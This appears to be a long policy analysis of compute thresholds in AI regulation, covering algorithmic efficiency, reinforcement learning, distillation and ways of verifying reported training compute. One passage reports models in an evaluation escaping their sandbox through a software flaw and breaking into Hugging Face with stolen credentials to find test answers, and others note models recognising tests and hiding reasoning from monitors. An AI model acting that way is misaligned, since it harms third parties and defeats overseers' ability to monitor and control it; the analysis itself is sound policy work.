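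Some workloads belong to several categories at once. An internal coding agent may fix the billing system and then a training program. The company can separate the two uses if it keeps the agent's transcripts and reads or classifies them. A single training run is harder to divide. A developer might train a smaller version of an existing model to serve customers at lower cost, then also use it to run more research agents. At the time of training, the developer didn't yet know how much it would use the model for each purpose.

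### What a breakdown gives away

A breakdown of compute by use can reveal more than a training total does. If a company's research share jumped from 40 to 70 per cent in a fortnight, rivals could guess that a large training run had begun, months before any product appeared. If they also knew how many chips the company had, the share used to serve customers would help them estimate its costs and profit margins.

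Confidential filing would avoid most of this and still let a state enforce a cap, but people outside the government would have to trust the regulator's word that a slowdown was real. Delayed publication might reveal that a developer had falsely claimed to pause, but six months too late.

Customers have their own interest in secrecy. A developer can count tokens without reading anyone's messages, but classifying how people use a model may require reading those messages. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries, unlike monitoring training runs, affects users' privacy. Dean and Larsen's log omits the transcripts of customers who opt out of storage, so a company has less evidence for classifying their use.

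### Research that needs little compute

A limit on research compute slows AI development only if researchers are short of compute. The Effective Altruism Forum essay's proposal to slow progress in algorithms by capping R&D compute depends on the assumption that they are. The assumption is plausible for large experiments, but many useful experiments are small. Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B using experiments of at most 10^22 FLOP each, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used in the final training run.

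If a company with 100,000 H100s cut capabilities research to 20 per cent of its compute, it would still have 20,000 chips for that research. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 68 experiments of that size every day. The cut would probably slow the company down, because 20,000 chips could not train a frontier model quickly and some methods that work in small experiments fail at scale. But its researchers could still make many discoveries, and some ideas need hardly any computation.

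Growth in a company's total compute can also cancel a cut in the share used for capabilities research. A company that reduces that share from 66 to 20 per cent will be using as much compute for capabilities research as before once its total is 3.3 times as large. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts grew about ninefold in the two years to the end of 2025, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate, growth would cancel the cut in a little over a year, or sooner if newer chips did more work for the same power. Anyone using the shares to judge a slowdown would therefore also need to know the company's total compute.

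When OpenAI published figures for the prediction error of its pre-trained models in November 2026, it suggested using this measure to pace development, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. The measure doesn't depend on how much compute a company uses. A better algorithm would lower the error even if the researcher who found it had used very few chips. But the error describes pre-training, so it would miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, tools or longer reasoning. Companies would also have to measure it on the same text, and OpenAI's figures use internal test data.

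## Does training compute track capability and danger?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied to OpenAI's suggestion that companies use the prediction error of their pre-trained models to decide how fast to proceed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he published the error curves of successive Claude models and argued that error alone leaves out much of what makes a model capable. His figures also matter for compute thresholds, because the case for them assumes that more compute lowers error and that lower error makes a model more capable.

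A compute threshold meant to catch dangerous models assumes that more compute produces more capable models and that more capable models can do more harm. Pistillo and colleagues accept that performance follows compute, "with occasional surprising leaps", but warn that compute does not track every risk. Either assumption can fail on its own. A developer may get a very capable model from a modest training run, and a very capable model may do little harm because its safeguards work or because few people have access to it.

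### Models of one year and models of different years

When an analyst compares models released years apart, training compute and capability rise together. But developers of the later models also had better methods, so the comparison credits compute with some of what those methods achieved. A simple equation separates the two influences:

Score = a + b × log10(training compute) + c × years

Here b is how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds among models of the same date, and c is how many points a year of better methods adds at the same compute. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of 10^(c/b) each year.

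In practice b and c are hard to tell apart, because the largest training runs have grown steadily, by about fourfold a year (0.6 powers of ten). Suppose the best score rises by 11 points a year. Every row of this table, which uses invented numbers, fits that rise:

| Points from tenfold compute (b) | Points from a year of better methods (c) | Yearly rise in the best score | Yearly fall in compute for the same score |
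|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.6 | 11 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 3.2 times |
| 6 | 7.4 | 11 | 17 times |

An analyst who studied only the best model of each year would find a near-perfect correlation between compute and score in all three cases, so could not tell which one was true. To find out, the analyst would need to study models off the main trend, such as small models trained with the newest methods or models of very different sizes released in the same year.

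Kaplan's comparison includes four OpenAI models released between May 2024 and April 2025. He compared their pre-training error with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pre-training error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
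| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pre-training error, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest error but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on pre-training error would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Across the four models, error explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores.

That percentage deserves little weight by itself, because Kaplan chose the models to make a point and four are too few for a general statistic. Adding GPT-3.5, a much weaker model with an error of about 0.99, would probably restore most of the expected relation. But Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical errors and scored 130, 133 and 140. Prediction error can therefore distinguish models whose pre-training differs greatly, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5, but fail to distinguish models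 that differ mainly in what came after pre-training.

All of this concerns error rather than compute. The compute a developer needs to reach a given error depends on its methods, which keep improving.

### How fast the same result gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result was falling about threefold a year. In December 2025 it put the rate at about sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. At a rate of r, the compute needed after t years is the original amount divided by r multiplied by itself t times. For a result that first took 10^26 FLOP:

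| Years later | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years the two central estimates differ by a factor of eight, and the full range is far wider. At a rate of 1, meaning no improvement in methods, the same result would still take 10^26 FLOP. At a rate of 50 it would take only 8 × 10^20, less than Meta used for some of its small Llama 3.1 experiments. Researchers agree that methods improve, but the range is too wide for a legislature to work out how often to revise a threshold.

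On the central estimates, a developer with 10^25 FLOP could achieve a result that once took 10^26 after about 25 months at the lower rate of progress, or 15 months at the higher one. A legislature that cut its threshold tenfold, as Anthropic proposes, would offset roughly that much progress and then have to cut it again.

Leading developers benefit from better methods and larger runs at the same time. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, the combined effect is the same as a 12-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods. On a logarithmic scale, larger runs contribute 56 per cent of that increase and better methods 44 per cent. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, the shares are reversed.

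Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argue in an essay that regulators could keep up by revising their thresholds from time to time if better pre-training were the only change. They are more concerned about other ways of improving a model, such as reinforcement learning and distillation, because little is known about how much capability each adds per operation or how they affect one another. Lowering the threshold by a fixed factor would not correct for this uncertainty.

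### What reinforcement learning changed

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and Epoch AI thinks compute was then a reasonable proxy for capability. Developers who wanted a better model mostly had to train a bigger one on more data, until reasoning models let them improve capability with less training compute.

The essay compares GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o answered 48 per cent correctly and o1 answered 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. It expects that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

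The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it relies on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. That guess is made more plausible by Kaplan's figures, in which the two models have about the same pre-training error. Second, o1 reasons at length before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation when it is used, and it is impossible to tell how much from the scores alone.

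DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, is a clearer example because DeepSeek tested the same model at different points in its training. It scored 10 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. This stage added about 20 per cent to the compute used in pre-training, and the largest training runs grow by that much in about seven weeks. A regulator looking at total compute would have had little reason to expect a different kind of model.

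Results in competition mathematics probably overstate how much training compute improves capability in general. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so reinforcement learning gets a clear signal. The same compute could produce much smaller gains in skills that are harder to grade, such as planning a research project.

When the essay was written in 2025, the compute used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in about five months. Reasoning training cannot grow that fast for much longer, because a company soon runs out of chips. After that, more reinforcement learning requires a bigger budget, and training compute might again track capability more closely,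 if the total includes the attempts a model generates during training. Epoch AI is less hopeful and warns that if reinforcement learning remains as productive at larger scales, a developer could stay far below a compute threshold and still exceed the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch.

### Help from other models and from tools

Through distillation, a student model can gain ability from a teacher model without a large training run of its own. In the version Epoch AI describes, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's raw scores for every possible next token. These scores contain more information than the teacher's text because they also show which alternatives the teacher scored as likely. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and took only 3 per cent of the compute.

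If that ratio held for a modern model whose teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the student would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both the American and the European thresholds. DistilBERT is a small and much older kind of language model, so the ratio may not carry over. But distillation has become common among leading developers because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, distilled the small and medium versions of Llama 4 from a larger model called Behemoth.

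Synthetic data has a similar effect. Generating the training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, and the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also check the quality of existing data or add worked steps to a mathematics problem. Counting the operations used for this work would not show how much a model learned from it.

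The quality of the feedback during reinforcement learning also matters. OpenAI's researchers credited part of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a model that judged answers, which they called a universal verifier. With a better verifier, the same amount of reinforcement learning can improve a model more, and the compute used to train the verifier does not count toward the model's training total under the European Commission's rules.

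Developers can make a model more capable after training by giving it tools, which doesn't change its training compute. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives a Claude model access to files and outside software, and OpenAI's o3 does considerably better on tests with tools than without. A regulator who looks only at training compute may therefore underestimate what the product can do, as may an evaluator who tests the model without tools.

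Despite these examples, Epoch AI does not want regulators to abandon compute. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute, so regulators could still use a threshold to choose which models to examine, even if it predicted those models' abilities badly.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is evidence against that expectation. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI judged that it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. A compute threshold set just below GPT-4.5's total might have missed GPT-5.

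OpenAI's own error figures fit this judgement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads them as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-5 came between those two, and GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower error than GPT-4. GPT-5's error should have been lower still if OpenAI had pre-trained it with more compute than GPT-4.5 and methods at least as good. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

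The figures have some technical problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have fully corrected for the change. It also admits that it had little test data that the models had not seen. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

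Error began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and thezvi describes the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. The weak connection between pre-training and capability from 2023 to 2025 may have been limited to a period when reinforcement learning was new and developers could get large gains from it with little compute. But OpenAI published error figures without compute totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

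### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家, these include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. His statement is the most direct evidence yet from a leading developer on whether training compute tracks capability. McCandlish also said that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up as AI systems take over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

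A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had made a similar point when OpenAI published its errors. Writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, they said that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain what he counted. Suppose a model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train and its attempts during reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10^25. The model is above 10^26 under a rule that counts both, as California's does, but below it if only pre-training counts. Anthropic probably used the legal definition, since McCandlish was discussing the legal threshold, but he did not say so. "Most" is also imprecise, because Anthropic releases small models alongside large ones, and its largest of the year could be well above 10^26.

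Anthropic has an interest in the subject, since the statement supports its proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 and makes the company look unusually efficient. But McCandlish said a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and would have more models brought under the rules. He added that Anthropic cannot see other companies' training figures, so its belief about their efficiency is a guess.

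If the belief is correct, compute is a poor way to compare companies even at a single moment. At Epoch AI's two central rates, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of a rival's needs only a third to a sixth of the compute for the same result. The rival's model would look more capable by FLOP total even though the two models were equally capable.

Developers already hold the data that would settle how closely compute tracks capability. Kaplan has matched errors to capability scores, and what is missing is the compute. For each model, an analyst would need:

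- FLOP totals for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, counted in the same way at every company
- the identity of any teacher model and its training compute
- scores on one fixed set of tests, with a fixed amount of computation per answer and the same tools
- the date when training ended

With perhaps 50 such models, including small recent ones, the analyst could separately estimate b and c from the earlier equation and see whether b has shrunk since reasoning models appeared. A developer could also answer part of the question by pre-training one design at several sizes, giving each model the same reinforcement learning, and measuring how much of the difference between them remained.

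### From capability to danger

Even a perfect measure of general capability would miss some dangers, because a model can be dangerous through a narrow ability. Specialised biology models are the clearest example. xTrimoPGLM, the protein model in Hooker's argument, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a seventeenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's, so neither threshold would cover it even if it were dangerous.

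Suppose two teams each use 10^22 FLOP to train the same kind of model on genetic sequences, and one team leaves out viruses that infect people. The compute figures are the same, but only the model trained on those viruses is likely to be much help to someone who wants to alter one. A regulator would learn more from a list of the training data than from the compute figures. General benchmarks would not help either, because these models do not write programs or answer science questions in words.

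For general-purpose models, danger also depends on safeguards and on what a model can access. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how good its models were at hacking, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service for fetching software libraries.

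The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

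One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI called more capable. Neither switching off the filters nor the flaw in the sandbox changed how much compute OpenAI had used to train them. The break-in required a good deal of capability, but the same models might have done no damage with their filters on or without that flaw. The attack also came from an internal test, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it.

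Larger models may even behave better. IT之家 reports automated misalignment scores from Anthropic's recent system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. A lower score means less behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. From smallest to largest pre-training scale, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that the models have also become better at recognising tests, so the trend may partly reflect good behaviour that would not continue outside them.

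How a developer uses its compute could matter as much as the total. Kaplan expects a cap on pre-training alone to push companies toward more reinforcement learning. If the tasks they use reward the wrong thing, a model may learn to seek a high score by any available means. The models behaved this way in the Hugging Face attack, when they went looking for test answers, although nobody has shown that a particular flaw in training caused it. A smaller base model with a lot of badly designed reinforcement learning might be more dangerous than a larger one with less.

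Kaplan concedes that a more capable pre-trained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor the written reasoning see less of it. Claude Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. Kaplan still thinks developers could catch specific misconduct, such as sandbox escapes and tampering with tests, if they made their monitoring models more capable as the main models grew.

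California's legislators acknowledged in a finding of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### The Hugging Face incident and the 10^26 threshold

According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the scope of regulation because the current threshold relies on 10^26 FLOP alone. If he is right, the threshold missed the most prominent AI incident of the year. His claim requires that the models involved were trained with less compute than the threshold, but he has said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the claim without the training compute totals for GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model.

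KQED gives a different reason why OpenAI did not have to report the attack. California's law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also says the law sets a high bar for reportable incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage.

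According to National Law Review, the law separately tests whether the developer is a frontier developer and whether the event is serious enough to count. If Epoch AI's hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 alone probably makes OpenAI a frontier developer. But several of the incidents the law lists must involve a frontier model, so the compute of the particular model can still matter.

According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack was not serious enough to be reportable, regardless of the models' compute, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have been enough by itself. If McCandlish is also right, broadening the definition of an incident would not have been enough by itself either, and California would need to change both the threshold and the definition.

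California has focused on incident reporting. When Governor Newsom ordered new recommendations in September, he asked how companies could report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio. The recommendations of November 2026 would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They also call for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, according to the governor's announcement. Read literally, that would include developers with no model above 10^26 FLOP, though a bill could define the companies more narrowly.

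### What would show whether compute predicts harm

Incident reports could eventually show whether models trained with more compute do more damage, but a simple count would mislead because it ignores how much people use each model. Suppose models above a compute threshold were involved in ten serious incidents in a year, and models below it in two. If people used the larger models 100 times as much, the smaller ones were involved in 20 times as many incidents for the same amount of use. Besides usage and training compute, an analyst would need to know which safeguards were on and what tools each model had.

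The record of incidents is also incomplete in a way that favours secretive companies. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED pointed out that the others might have had failures too. In November, the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the developers that disclose such incidents also train unusually large or efficient models, any correlation between compute and incidents will be distorted.

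Tests could show whether training compute tracks danger without waiting for models to cause damage. Evaluators could choose models from the whole range of training compute, including many below 10^25 FLOP, and measure how much each helps a person with a harmful task or how often it evades monitoring. They could run every test with safeguards on and off to separate what a model can do from what its users can get it to do. Biology models would need their own tests, designed around particular tasks. If few models below a threshold proved dangerous even without safeguards, the threshold would be a sound filter for now, but evaluators would have to repeat the tests as training methods improved.

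## Can a reported figure be checked?

Analysts studying whether compute predicts harm and regulators applying a threshold both need accurate totals. At present, they mostly have to trust the figures developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical check on those figures.

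Suppose a company tells the European Commission that it trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An official could have three separate doubts:

- **Accuracy.** The training that the company describes may have taken more or less compute than it says. The official can compare estimates made by different methods, repeat parts of the training, or ask the cloud company how many chips it supplied.
- **Coverage.** The figure may be right for pre-training but leave out reinforcement learning, synthetic data or the model the company started from. To find out, the official needs logs that link every job to the model it helped to produce.
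- **Undeclared runs.** The company, or another one, may have trained a large model and reported nothing. The official then has no report to check and has to look for chips, data centres, electricity use or an employee willing to talk.

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold may also find a way. All of these checks catch honest mistakes more easily than deliberate evasion.

### How outsiders estimate a total

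If a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can use the same two formulas as the developer. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind its database of models, prefers the architecture method because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. For example, OpenAI said that training iGPT-L, an image model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50 per cent utilisation, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

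When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training time, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. The estimate is the median over all the benchmarks. This works only if the unknown model gets about as much capability from its compute as the models used to fit the curve.

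Epoch AI labels its estimates by how uncertain they are, and each label corresponds to a 90 per cent range. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. A speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of about 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which includes both the European and the American thresholds.

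### How accurate the estimates are

To test the benchmark method, Epoch AI hid the compute of models whose totals were known and estimated it from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0. Errors of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24.

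Comparing estimates with figures that developers disclosed later would be a harder test, but developers of closed models have disclosed too few figures to allow it. Even Sam McCandlish's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models gave no total for any single model.

Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train GPT-4.5 by two methods, which gave very different results, and only OpenAI knows which is closer. The estimate based on benchmarks is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. The estimate based on hardware is 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a range entirely above the threshold.

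Remarks about cost offer another rough check. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate for that model is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's remark, but a compute total half as large would be equally compatible.

### Why estimates became scarce

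By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It gave no compute estimate for eight of the 33. For o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an estimate from the curve relating models' scores to their training compute would have been too high, because long reasoning also raises scores. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the models used to fit the curve and probably benefited from better methods, so its estimate would also have been too high.

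By 2026 both problems affected most leading models, whose developers still kept parameter counts and the amount of training data secret. A table that Epoch AI published with its 2026 comparison of open and closed models lists no training compute for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and marks the entry "Unverified".

Epoch AI has recently measured things that are easier to observe, such as chip sales, data centres and spending. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of it had gone on H100s at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, it would have paid for about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, or 70 training runs at the American threshold. The money also paid for serving customers and experiments, so readers can infer almost nothing from the spending figure about the size of any one run.

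### What a regulator could use

Officials can demand records that outsiders never see. Two surveys from 2026 assess the methods they could use. In April, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international agreements, where a country might be hiding its chips. It assessed which measures would still work if the compute needed for a dangerous model kept falling.

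| Evidence | What it would show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two estimates from the developer | Whether the reported inputs fit together | Possible now under EU law |
| Training logs with replay | Whether the logged steps produced the model | Tested on small models |
| Cloud-provider records | The most a customer could have computed | Records exist, but regulators do not routinely receive them |
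| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips were running | Meters exist, but cannot identify AI work by themselves |
| Satellite images | Where the large data centres are | Researchers already use them |
| Chip registry | Who holds the chips, and where | Near-term proposal |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research and development |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now, but labour-intensive |

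The easiest check is to ask the developer for estimates by both standard methods and see whether they agree. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the company had broken the rules. For differences between two and ten, an official would have to ask for the inputs and use judgement. The check can expose mistakes like the one in Writer's published figures, which implied that its chips ran at 99 per cent of their peak speed. A developer that lied consistently would still pass, because it supplies all the numbers.

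Officials could also use benchmark scores for spot checks on models that are supposedly far below a threshold, where a twofold error wouldn't matter. Reasoning models would need separate treatment. Employees can reveal information that isn't in any document, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report violations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities consider whether this protection is enough for employees of AI developers and cloud companies.

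### Logs that an auditor can test

A training log is more useful if nobody can change it later without detection. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign a record of each run and tie it to the exact model file that the run produced. The record would identify the data, code and chip type, and give the start and end times and a checksum of the training log (a short code that changes if anyone edits the log). A signature proves who made the record and that it has not changed since, but not that the record was accurate. The proposed fields also omit the number of chips, so an auditor would still need the log itself to calculate compute.

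Auditors can check whether a training log is accurate by rerunning parts of the training. The developer saves the model's complete state at regular intervals. An auditor loads one saved state, repeats the logged steps on the logged data, and compares the result with the next saved state. If each state leads to the next and the last one is the released model, the developer cannot have left out steps that shaped the model. The auditor can then add up the tokens and calculate the FLOP.

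The chain has to begin with an untrained model, or the auditor also needs the record of how the starting model was trained. The chain shows only the data the model learned from, so it leaves out the computation used to generate synthetic samples that the developer discarded.

Auditors can replay a random sample of the logged steps instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, of including at least one false step. This holds whether the run had ten thousand steps or ten million. If only one step were false, the sample would probably miss it.

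Replaying a computation exactly is difficult because chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences build up over many steps. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers avoided this problem by fixing the order of every calculation, so anyone can replay any step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. *OVIG* (2026) instead allows small differences in results between kinds of hardware. The auditor then has to set a tolerance tight enough to reject falsely reported runs but loose enough to accept honestly reported ones.

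*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested the idea on a falsified log. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps, reported false measurements at two steps and skipped the update at another. The verifier accepted the first seven steps it checked and rejected the eighth, step 35, where the log recorded an update of size zero but the replay produced one of about 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and verification took about 145, or 40 per cent as long.

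Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays to reduce the work of checking. They report that the method adds little work for the trainer or the verifier, but they tested it only on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 times as large as the largest of these.

Replay requires the auditor to see the data and the model. Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it had trained a model by a stated procedure without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that proving training is substantially harder than proving inference, because training takes far longer and each step depends on the last. Ansari describes a simpler proposal, in which the developer and the regulator would run the checks on a neutral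 computing cluster that they both trust.

### What cloud companies know

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. These records are especially useful for checking figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, because, according to Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the two companies' capacity. The records are a less independent check on Google, which trains models in its own data centres.

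Suppose the records show that a customer rented 20,000 H100s in one connected cluster for 90 days. At 60 per cent of the 16-bit peak speed, which is more than most large training runs achieve, those chips could have performed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is good evidence that a model trained only on this cluster is below the American threshold. But the records don't show whether the model is above the European threshold, because the customer may have used most of the time for experiments.

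A provider can learn more from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers trying to mislead them. Even with honest customers, 95 per cent may not be enough. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of job, it will flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Officials would need billing records to narrow the list to jobs large enough to matter.

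The legal obstacles to checking a reported figure are bigger than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or have to enforce its law abroad. They suggest starting with a voluntary scheme, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof. Rules that make cloud companies identify their large customers would also help officials find developers that have reported nothing. President Biden's 2023 order required this for foreign customers.

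### Why electricity and chip counts only set a limit

A chip can perform only a limited number of operations in an hour, and it needs electricity to run. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has, or how much power they draw, can therefore calculate the most computation the company could have done.

Epoch AI's formula for power starts with 700 watts for each of the cluster's 20,000 H100s, then multiplies by 1.82 to include the rest of the servers and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. The cluster would draw about 27.5 megawatts, or use 59 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. An official who had that energy figure from a meter could work back to 43 million chip-hours, and then to between 3 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on utilisation. Leaving out the factor of 1.82 would nearly double the FLOP estimate.

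All of this assumes that the chips spent the whole time training one model. If they spent half of it answering customers' questions, the meter reading might hardly change, but the training total would fall by half.

Electricity use alone doesn't show that a building is used for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, could also come from a paper mill, a smelter or one of at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

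Counts of a whole company's chips have the same weakness on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.7 million H100s would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025, and about a tenth of its R&D compute spending went to final training runs in 2024. If both shares held, all its final runs together would take about 10^27 FLOP, a twentieth of the limit set by the chip count.

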